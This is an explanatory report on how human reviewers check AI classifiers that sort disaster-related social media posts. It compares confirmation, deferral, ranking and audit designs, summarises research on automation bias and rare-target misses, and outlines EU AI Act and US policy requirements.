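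Wrong labels do more damage here than in the other designs, because the classifier repeats them on posts that nobody checks. One safeguard is to have people vote. *Enabling Digital Health by Automatic Classification of Short Messages* (2016) describes a version of AIDR for text messages sent to UNICEF, in which a message got a label if two out of three people agreed on it. This guards against one careless labeller but requires several people to read each message. People are also most likely to disagree about vague messages, so these may never enter the training data.

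Another safeguard is to control the order in which people see posts. In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2020) distinguish mistakes, which people make because they haven't yet learned a category, from slips, which they make even though they know it. For example, after a long run of irrelevant posts, a labeller may mark a relevant one as irrelevant because that answer comes to mind most easily. In laboratory and crowdsourcing experiments on disaster posts, label quality depended on the order of the posts. The team then built a method that accounts for slips when choosing which posts people label, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate with the same number of human labels.

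### Confirming every alert

Here a person reads each flagged post and either passes it to a responder or rejects it. This removes false alarms, and a careful reader can also correct a wrong category or place. But it never recovers a discarded request, because the reviewers see only what the filter has passed on:

$$\text{final recall} = \text{filter recall} \times \text{share of urgent alerts that reviewers confirm}$$

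If the filter's recall is 80% and reviewers confirm 95% of the urgent posts they read, the final recall is 76%, and perfect reviewers would raise it only to 80%.

During Hurricane Dorian in September 2019, 28 trained volunteers from a community emergency response team in Montgomery County, Maryland, checked Twitter images that software had already sorted. The deployment dealt with pictures of damage instead of pleas for help. *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* (Imran, Qazi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the volunteers went through 29,136 images in 42 hours and could judge 28,050 of them. Most batches contained every image the software had marked as showing damage, along with some it had marked as undamaged.

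| | Software marked "damage" | Software marked "no damage" |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers saw damage | 2,088 | 712 |
| Volunteers saw none | 5,954 | 19,296 |

If the volunteers had only confirmed alerts, they would have checked 8,042 images and removed 5,954 false alarms. They would have missed all 712 damaged scenes that the software had not flagged, a quarter of all the damage they found. Half of those 712 showed severe damage, and many showed floods or were poorly lit. The software's training images had included few floods, which made it less suited to a hurricane.

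The study gives the software's precision as 0.89, which seems to contradict the table. That figure matches an average over both answers, weighted by how common each one was, so it mostly reflects the many undamaged images. Precision for "damage" alone was 26%. Recall for damage was 75% among the images the volunteers judged, but it was probably lower overall because they judged only some of the images marked as undamaged.

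### Deferring uncertain posts

With deferral, the model handles the posts it is confident about and passes the others to a person. A simple version uses two thresholds on the model's urgency score. Posts above the upper threshold go straight to responders, the system discards those below the lower one, and a person reads the rest.

A reviewer in this design can catch borderline errors of both kinds, including some requests that a single threshold would have discarded, which is an advantage over confirming alerts. The reviewer can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, because the model doesn't send those messages for review. For example, it may misclassify a plea in unusual words as a complaint about the phone network with high confidence.

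Deferring low-confidence posts to a person can miss most of a model's errors. The fine-tuned Llama described earlier averaged 97.3% confidence in its wrong answers. If the system had deferred every post on which the model was less than 90% confident, a person would have seen at most 27% of the errors, because a larger share below 90% would have pulled the average under 97.3%.

Another form of deferral is to let the model label a message as too vague to judge, as Khullar and colleagues did with health messages. This has the same weakness, because staff who read the vague messages still won't see the emergencies that the model labeled as routine.

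A system can also defer a post to a reviewer when two models disagree about it, or when a model leaves a required field empty. Disagreement exposes errors that only one model makes, but models trained on similar text may both misread the same plea for help. There seems to be no published test of deferral on disaster posts with real reviewers, so estimates of its value have to rely on models' error rates and their confidence in wrong answers.

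With deferral, nobody checks the posts that go straight to responders, so false alarms among them lead to wasted trips. An agency can avoid this by having a person confirm high-confidence alerts too, and using the model's uncertainty only to decide which extra posts to read.

### Ranking everything and hiding nothing

In a ranking-only design, the model puts every post in order and people read down the list as far as they can. *Social-EOC* (Purohit, Castillo and colleagues, 2018) describes a ranking of this kind for emergency operations centres. It orders requests by how "serviceable" they are, using a model of the elements that a serviceable request contains. A later version, *Ranking & Grouping Social Media Requests for Emergency Services Using Serviceability Model* (Purohit, Castillo and Pandey), also groups the requests.

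Because the software keeps every post, people can still find one that it ranked too low. A volunteer heading for Canal Road can search for the street name and find the insulin post at position 6,000. The night shift can read further down the list when fewer posts are coming in.

When people simply read the list from the top, though, the point where they stop still acts as a threshold. If they stop after 800 of 10,000 posts, nobody has looked at the other 9,200, even though the agency can truthfully say that it hid nothing. Showing the number of unread posts beside the list, with the age of the oldest, would make them harder to forget.

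### Auditing discarded posts, and who should do it

Unlike confirmation or deferral, an audit can find requests that the model discarded with high confidence. However, it misses requests outside the sample and posts that the system never collected. In the Dorian deployment, the volunteers found one damaged scene for every 28 images marked as undamaged. An auditor looking for urgent requests should expect to find far fewer.

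Auditing the discarded posts needs its own hours and preferably its own person. If the people reading alerts also do the audit, they will drop it when the queue grows, which is also when the filter discards the most posts. The auditor needs a direct line to a dispatcher so that urgent requests found in the audit don't wait for the day's report. The auditor also needs someone who will act on the results by lowering the threshold, rewriting a definition or adding a search term.

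The person who set the threshold shouldn't be the only auditor, because each missed urgent request an audit finds is evidence that they set it too high. Reports in a language the main team doesn't read need an auditor who reads that language.

An auditor should probably judge each post before seeing the software's label. In the Dorian deployment, the screen highlighted the software's answer, and volunteers agreed with it or chose another. This speeds up the work but makes automation bias more likely. The findings of Pandey and colleagues suggest that slips are likely during long runs of irrelevant posts, and a pile of discarded posts is an extremely long run. Mixing the audit sample with flagged posts, without showing which is which, would break it up.

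### Readers who know the language or the place

After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people could send a free text message to the number 4636. Volunteers who spoke Haitian Creole or French, many of them abroad, translated, categorized and mapped each message. *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* reports that the volunteers handled more than 40,000 messages in the first six weeks. They knew local places, slang, abbreviations and spellings. According to Munro (2010), a map built into the platform gave them the exact coordinates of any location they clicked, and the median time from receiving a message to sending responders the finished report was under ten minutes.

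This is fast, but the pace was uneven, averaging about 40 messages an hour over the six weeks and peaking at more than 5,000. Eight hours at the peak rate would have produced the six-week total, so either the peak was brief or the volunteers handled only part of it.

Readers like these catch errors that other reviewers can't see, such as a mistranslated plea or a misunderstood nickname for a neighbourhood. Someone from the flooded town would know which temple the insulin post refers to. In Haiti, they could also catch any urgent message they received, because they read the messages themselves before any model had discarded some. If an agency first filters the messages with a model that handles Creole poorly, the model will discard the ones that most need a Creole speaker.

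Assigning posts to readers by place also has a weakness, because the software has to work out the place first. A post that names no town may go to nobody, so such posts need a default reader.

### The same 10,000 posts under three designs

The first filter in the earlier example flagged 800 of 10,000 posts, including 160 urgent ones, and discarded the other 40 urgent posts. This section compares designs on the same posts, assuming that reviewers take ten seconds a post, finish in time to help and judge everything they read correctly. Real reviewers make errors, so there would be more misses under every design.

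For deferral, suppose the model sends the 200 posts it is surest about straight to responders, and 100 of them are urgent. A person reviews the other 600 flagged posts and the 600 highest-scoring discarded posts. The results depend on how many of the 40 missed requests are among those discarded posts, so the table shows one case where half of the 40 are included and one where a tenth are. In the audit design, people check all 800 alerts and also read 400 randomly chosen discarded posts.

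| Design | Posts read | Reading time | Urgent posts missed | False alarms sent to responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every alert | 800 | 2 h 13 min | 40 | 0 |
| Defer, with half the misses uncertain | 1,200 | 3 h 20 min | 20 | 100 |
| Defer, with a tenth of the misses uncertain | 1,200 | 3 h 20 min | 36 | 100 |
| Confirm alerts and audit 400 discards | 1,200 | 3 h 20 min | about 38 | 0 |

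Confirming alerts recovers none of the 40 missed requests. Deferral recovers 20 of them if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but only four if they aren't. Either way, it sends responders 100 unchecked false alarms. A person could check the 200 confident alerts in 33 minutes, which would be well worth the time if even one of those false alarms would have sent a boat to the wrong house.

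The audit in the table recovers only about two requests directly. To recover 20 this way, staff would have to read half of the discarded posts, which would take almost 13 hours. The audit is mainly useful for checking whether the model's confidence is reliable. One day's audit isn't enough to show this, but over ten similar days, random audits of this size would find about nine urgent posts outside the uncertain group if half the misses are in that group, and about 16 if only a tenth are.

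On these assumptions, reviewers are best used to confirm every alert, read the discarded posts just below the threshold and keep a small random audit running. The first two tasks involve reading 1,400 posts, which takes just under four hours, and leave between 20 and 36 requests missed. An agency that can spare only two hours should either confirm alerts and accept the 40 missed requests, or raise the threshold slightly and use the time saved for an audit.

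### What tests with people have measured

Hundreds of papers describe ways to show people messages that software has filtered, ranked or summarised, according to Purohit and colleagues. Few studies measure how many urgent posts those people then find.

The largest project on human and machine teams for this work began in March 2020. *Human-AI Teaming for COVID-19 Response* (Hughes, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) describes six months in which 120 volunteers labelled tweets from the Washington, D.C. area for emergency managers. They marked whether each tweet was relevant to the pandemic and whether it described risky or preventive behaviour. A classifier trained on their labels had an F1 score of 0.73 on relevance. The researchers also watched volunteers each label 500 tweets while explaining their choices aloud. In a second round, volunteers relabelled tweets that the classifier had already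 sorted. The researchers held 61 interviews in all.

Each participant in the first round had three one-hour sessions. If those sessions covered the full 500 tweets, each tweet took about 22 seconds, more than twice the ten seconds assumed above. Talking aloud and giving several labels per tweet would have slowed people down, but ten seconds may still be too short for careful reading. At 22 seconds each, confirming the 800 alerts in the example would take almost five hours.

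The project's 0.73 measures the classifier's performance, not the people's, and relevance to a pandemic is a much broader category than a plea for rescue. The project's most useful lesson may be that an agency that wants volunteers to audit a filter during a flood should recruit and train them beforehand. Hughes and colleagues had worked with the lead emergency manager since 2018, and they argue that agencies rarely want to bring in untested people or software once a disaster has begun.

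*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (2025) measured how accurately 61 people made decisions in disaster scenarios. The 12 who worked in rescue or relief were right 65% of the time, the 30 volunteers 61% and the 19 people affected by disasters 66%. The groups were small and the task wasn't sorting posts, so this is only weak evidence that volunteers can review about as well as professionals. The results also suggest that agencies shouldn't treat any reviewer's answer as certain.

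*A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (2025) reports a pilot outside disaster work in which six experts labelled 28 suicide-related reports for factors such as alcohol problems. Their accuracy was 81.6% alone and 83.3% with AI help, and they spent about 62 seconds less on each report with help. The accuracy gain is too small to mean much with six people. Everyone also worked without help first, so practice could explain part of both improvements. If the time saving is real, reviewers could read more posts in the same shift, which could do more to reduce missed requests than slightly better judgement on each post.

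### Systems that people used in a disaster

#### A volunteer map after the 2023 earthquakes

Within hours of the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, Turkish programmers began building Afetharita ("disaster map"), a public map of calls for help. Hugging Face's *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time* explains how it worked. Survivors and relatives were posting addresses on social media, often as screenshots. Software extracted the text from the images, a language model fine-tuned for Turkish picked out the addresses, and a map service turned them into coordinates. Another model sorted the posts by need, such as shelter or food.

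People reviewed the models more than the individual posts. Volunteers labelled tweets to train the model that sorted needs. To test the address model, people could enter a tweet and flag the output as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. This feedback resembles AIDR's use of human labels. It could improve later results, but it gave no way to recover a plea whose address the software had failed to read. The team focused on eliminating false negatives, ranked its models by recall and F1, and looked for the best threshold for each type of need. Neither Hugging Face nor Elci (2023), in *Turkey-Syria earthquakes*, describes anyone confirming each report before it appeared on the map.

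The volunteers knew that favouring recall risked letting in more false reports. Hugging Face notes that false reports of collapsed buildings heavily affected search and rescue. Gündoğmuş reports in *How an Open-Source Disaster Map Helped Thousands of Earthquake Survivors* that the map later gained a filter for data that reliable sources had verified. This is a sensible compromise, because a crew can choose verified reports while a neighbour with a car can look at everything. After the emergency period, the team kept only verified, non-personal information, partly to comply with data protection law.

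The map had 627,000 visitors, and its developers shared the data with aid groups. How much it helped is uncertain. Gündoğmuş reports an announcement that the map had helped the rescue association AKUT save 160 people within the first 72 hours. Elci quotes Furkan Kılıç, one of the main developers: "We don't know how many lives were saved with this map." Even a reliable count of rescues wouldn't show how many pleas never reached the map.

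#### District maps for the UN

Al-Emadi and colleagues worked on the same earthquakes with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), but gave responders maps of need by district. The model's overall recall was 0.72, but it varied widely by category. The model found 99% of reports of missing people, 48% of general requests for help and 40% of shelter posts. Reviewers can use the maps to compare districts, but they can't see which posts the model missed, so they can't recover the other 52% of general requests for help.

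The team also tried a longer prompt that described each category. Recall on requests for help fell from 48% to 23%, about the same as keyword matching at 24%, while precision rose from 55% to 69%. With the longer prompt, people confirming an agency's alerts would have seen fewer false alarms but also about half as many real requests. These figures are rough because they come from only 500 tweets.

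### Prototypes

*Tweets Under the Rubble* (2023), a research demonstration from the same disaster, collects tweets, identifies those calling for help, extracts details and shows them on an interactive map. It reports an F1 score of up to 98.3% for sorting tweets and 84.3% for extracting details. Al-Emadi and colleagues' best F1 on requests for help was 51%. The two projects used different test tweets and categories, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and an agency can learn little from a high score on a demonstration's own data about how many requests it would miss.

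#### The Texas A&M tool

Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (November 2026) announced a language model that sorts posts by type of event, by whether they are informative and by the kind of humanitarian information they contain. The tool is still under development and has not been used in an active disaster. For now, it produces categories that emergency staff could search for requests for aid or rescue. Someone reviewing the rescue category can reject false alarms there, but has no reason to look in another category for a rescue request that the model misclassified.

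The team plans to build an AI agent that emergency professionals can talk to during a disaster. Reviewers would instead see an answer to a question such as "Who needs a boat in the north of the county?" and would have to notice if someone was missing from it. If the agent lists the posts behind its answer, staff can check what it included, but they would still need an audit or a full, searchable list to find what it left out.

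#### A pipeline built around Cyclone Ditwah

Cyclone Ditwah killed more than 643 people in Sri Lanka in late 2025, and thousands of messages overwhelmed the country's Disaster Management Centre. *Large Language Model Pipelines for Crisis Intelligence* describes De Silva's system for sorting such messages into rescue, supplies, information and other. The test set had 50 invented messages modelled on posts from the cyclone. The paper's conclusion calls the work a proof of concept and leaves a live trial with the centre for later, although the abstract uses the word "deployment".

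The pipeline has one clear point for human review. If a message gives no district, the model must write "None" so that a person can work out the location. Deferral based on a missing field is safer than letting the model guess, but it does not catch a message that names a district and that the model puts in the wrong category.

For some incidents, the system also adds up a priority score that a person can check. Each of these incidents starts with five points and gains two if someone is over 60 or under five, three if the request is for rescue, and one if the person needs insulin or other medicine. The insulin post from the flooded house would score 11, assuming the grandmother is over 60. If the model labelled it a request for supplies, it would score eight, and a reviewer could see from the breakdown that the three points for rescue were missing. A score with a breakdown is much easier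 to correct than a bare score, provided the message reaches the scoring stage.

Elsewhere the pipeline drops material without human review. It treats messages of more than 150 tokens (word fragments, roughly 110 English words) as possible spam, then either shortens them or rejects them if they contain no crisis keywords. It logs and skips news feed entries that don't fit the required format. Skipping a badly formatted river level may do no harm, but a long plea that contains none of the listed keywords could be lost, like the posts that keyword searches miss. A person can at least read the log, and the simplest improvement would be to put rejected messages into a review queue as well.

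## How well reviewers catch errors and what the rules ask of them

Reviewers reject some correct alerts and accept some wrong labels, although the comparison of review designs assumed that they judge every post they read correctly. Researchers have hardly measured either error on disaster posts, so most of the numbers come from ambulance dispatch, radiology and laboratory experiments.

### Dispatchers who passed over correct alerts

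*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial closest to disaster work, which took place at Copenhagen's emergency medical service in 2018 and 2019. A model analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and dispatchers saw a prominent alert for a random half of the calls it flagged. They recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they were no faster with the alert.

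Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers it was meant to help recognised 77.5%. In 22 of the 318 confirmed cases with an alert, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest. One likely reason is that only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, or between four and five false alerts for each correct one. If dispatchers in both groups had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

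The first filter in the earlier example had a similar precision, 20%. If its reviewers also rejected 7% of the 160 urgent posts it found, they would lose 11 of them. The comparison is loose because a dispatcher can question the caller, while a reviewer has only the post. The trial was also too small to rule out a benefit from the alerts of up to about seven percentage points.

### Reviewers who accept wrong labels

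Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the opposite problem. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

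The drop would probably be smaller in triage. The radiologists had to choose a category on a scale of suspicion, where it is easy to accept a neighbouring category, while many pleas for rescue are unmistakable once someone reads them.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even reviewers trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no errors. If the errors affected only the three cases they appeared in, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. Some of that gap reflects the benefit of good advice, since the trial had no group working without advice.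 In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks that matched their own jobs, and several of the studies that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Volunteers from a flooded town may be less prone to it because they have a large stake. But the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts doing a familiar kind of task, and they still followed wrong suggestions.

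#### Which wrong labels people notice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company emissions tables. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of values that broke the definitions in the instructions. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these misses the suggestions caused. For one difficult table, only 21% of people accepted the correct suggestion, so difficulty clearly explains part of the result.

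A triage reviewer who has the post open would probably notice a wrong house number in the record. A plea for water misfiled under volunteering is more like the errors that people caught 31% of the time, because the reviewer has to remember how the agency defines its categories to notice it.

Reviewers may also learn how far to trust each label. In the earlier example, the filter is right in 20% of its alerts and 99.6% of its decisions to discard. A person who adjusts to those rates will doubt the alerts and trust the discards. Both habits are sensible for a typical post, but they lead to missed reports. How quickly people adjust is uncertain. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, though three is very few.

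### Why people miss rare pleas

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a machine's suggestion. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how many images contained one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their results and lists many later replications with letters, driving hazards, luggage and medical images.

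For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases in that workload then had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic, and seven of those 15 were found by all six readers in the later session. The setting changed along with the cancer rate, but people presumably try at least as hard with apparently real patients as they do in an experiment.

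The nearest evidence from disaster work comes from Pandey and colleagues, who had crowd workers sort short sequences of hurricane tweets. Each sequence had three tweets about affected people, two near the beginning and one after a long run of other tweets. The researchers rotated the three tweets among these positions, so the result can't be due to the last one being harder.

| Task | Errors when targets were common or recent | Errors when targets were rare or after a long gap |
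|---|---|---|
| Laboratory image search | 7% (half of images had a target) | 30% (1% had one) |
| Mammograms | 12% (half had cancer) | 30% (about 1% had cancer) |
| Baggage-screening game | 8% (items seen more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items seen less than 0.15% of the time) |
| Hurricane tweets | 32% and 18% (first two positions) | 48% (last position) |

The game figures in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* are for individual kinds of illegal item. This matters because urgent posts may be fairly common as a group while one kind, such as requests for search and rescue, is extremely rare. The tweet experiment is the most relevant but the weakest, with 44 usable responses from people earning $0.15 a task.

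#### How much carries over from images to posts

Part of the effect in images occurs because people don't look everywhere. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for letters. More than half of the misses in the ordinary condition happened because the person never looked at the target. A two-sentence post leaves little to search, so this part of the effect should matter less in triage. In the other misses, people looked straight at the target and didn't recognise it, which could easily happen to someone skimming posts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, which can also happen when people read text.

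*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers a more hopeful explanation, that many misses are hasty responses which people fix if they can go back. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that later work found this holds for easy searches but not for hard ones. Triage software should still have an undo button, because it is easy to add.

The effect probably does the most damage in audits, because urgent posts are much rarer among the discarded posts than in the alert queue. The earlier calculation for a clean audit assumed that the auditor recognises every urgent post. If the auditor recognises only a share $s$ of them, the largest plausible share of urgent posts in the pile becomes

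$$r \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

If reviewers read a sample of 3,000 from 100,000 discarded posts and find no urgent reports, up to about 100 missed reports could still plausibly be among the discarded posts, assuming reviewers catch every urgent report they read. If they catch only 70% ($s = 0.7$), the same rate as the radiologists in the clinic, that limit rises to about 143.

### Fatigue, time pressure and distress

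Research on disaster posts mentions fatigue more often than it measures it. Pandey and colleagues cite work showing that a high mental workload tires people and lowers the quality of labels, but they deliberately excluded workload and stress from their own experiments. It is therefore unknown how much recall a reviewer loses between the first and eighth hour of a shift.

People rely more on a machine's first suggestion when they are under time pressure, according to research that Beck and colleagues cite. In Beck and colleagues' own statistical model, people who took longer missed fewer of the AI's errors but also changed more values that were right. In experiments that Becker and colleagues review, enforced delays did not eliminate people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

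The clearest warning about distress comes from content moderation, where Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't show how distress affects accuracy, though, and none of the experiments above used casualty reports. Disaster reviewers from the affected area are the best at reading local place names, but they face the additional risk of finding a relative's name in the queue.

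### Which remedies help

#### Hiding the label at first

In a mammogram experiment, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing the computer's cues immediately with showing them after people had searched for themselves. Showing the cues after the search reduced misses overall and didn't increase false alarms. When the cues were optional, few people used them.

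This supports the earlier suggestion that auditors judge each post before they see the model's label, after which they could reconsider. But hiding the label does nothing if the queue contains only alerts, because the reviewer knows that the model flagged everything in it.

#### Inserting known urgent posts

Airports in many countries already use a similar method, in which software projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. Becker and colleagues tried this with letters. In one experiment, inserting known targets raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, people got no better at finding a type of target that never appeared among the inserted ones. If an agency's invented pleas all describe people stranded on rooftops, reviewers may get no better at noticing a plea from someone who has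 run out of insulin.

Chen and Howe compared this method with having two people read everything, at the same total workload. The inserted targets didn't convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from other images. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. An agency that considers a missed plea 200 times as bad as a false alarm could reasonably decide to try the method anyway, because it benefits when reviewers are more willing to call a post urgent, even if they are no better at telling which posts are.

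The method gives the auditor more to read. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, one image in six was a test, and at that rate an auditor reading 3,000 discarded posts would also read 600 invented ones. Far fewer would still help the agency measure how well its auditor finds pleas. If the auditor finds 15 of 20 invented pleas, $s$ in the formula above is about 0.75, though 20 pleas give only a rough estimate. The software must also keep invented pleas from reaching a dispatcher.

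#### Adding a second reader

If two reviewers each miss 30% of urgent posts and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 9%, but their errors usually are related because a plea that confuses one person tends to confuse another. Wolfe and colleagues found that two searchers together missed as many targets as the better of the two alone, but a later study cited by Becker and colleagues found that a second reader did help. The true benefit for posts is probably somewhere in between.

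The rule for combining the two reviewers' answers matters at least as much. The 9% miss rate applies if one vote is enough to pass a post on, but the same reviewers would miss 51% if both had to agree. A second reviewer who knows another language or district should also make different mistakes from the first, although none of these studies tested that.

#### Rotation and breaks

Pandey and colleagues suggest pauses, a limit on how many posts a person labels in a given time, and occasional reminders of what each category looks like, though they didn't test the first two. Becker and colleagues point out that inserted targets could show when a reviewer's performance is slipping and they need a break, which seems better than guessing the right shift length. Rotating reviewers off casualty reports is worth doing for the reviewers' sake, whether or not it improves recall.

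#### Showing the model's reasons

Explanations may not help reviewers spot bad labels. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations lowered performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any label, so fluency is little evidence that the label is right.

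A reason the reviewer can check at a glance may work better. If the screen highlights "no electricity" as the basis for an infrastructure label, a reviewer can see that the model missed "mum's oxygen machine has stopped" in the next sentence. The high catch rate for misspelt numbers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues fits this idea, but the experiment didn't test it.

#### Making corrections easy

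Beck and colleagues also found that people corrected the AI less often when they had to supply the right value themselves. Triage software should therefore let reviewers reject a label with one click and fill in the correct category later. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong values. They also rejected more correct values, so an agency shouldn't choose reviewers for their scepticism alone, but it might have at least one sceptic audit the discarded posts.

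### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements, short of a ban, to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, point 5(d), lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls from the public, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients.

These rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

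Whether the Act covers a social media filter depends mainly on the filter's intended use. The first part of point 5(d) may not apply, because a public post is not obviously an "emergency call", but the second part doesn't mention calls. If a fire service uses the filter's scores to decide which house gets the next boat, the filter helps set dispatch priority and is very probably covered. A district map for planning food deliveries probably isn't. A filter for private boat owners is a less clear case, because they may not count as an emergency service.

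The Act also exempts listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. A developer might claim this exemption for a tool that only reorders a list that staff read in full. The claim would be weak for a filter that discards posts, because dispatchers can't consider requests they never see.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is a modest safeguard, given that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse with flawed advice. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it doesn't expressly require anyone to read a sample of what a filter discards.

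### US federal and humanitarian policies

The main US federal document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. A FEMA tool that decided which rescue requests staff saw would plausibly qualify, although an agency could argue that the principal basis is the reviewer's judgement rather than the filter's score. That argument fails for posts the filter discards, because no reviewer judges them. The memorandum doesn't bind counties or volunteer groups, which handle many of the requests.

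Humanitarian organisations rely mostly on their own policies. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a policy on AI in 2024, but it covers only the committee's own work, not that of the separate national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. OCHA's 2021 Data Responsibility Guidelines deal with the safe, ethical and effective management of data. They affect who may see a family's address and how long an agency keeps it, but they don't limit how many urgent requests a filter may miss, so an aid agency that wants such a limit has to write its own.
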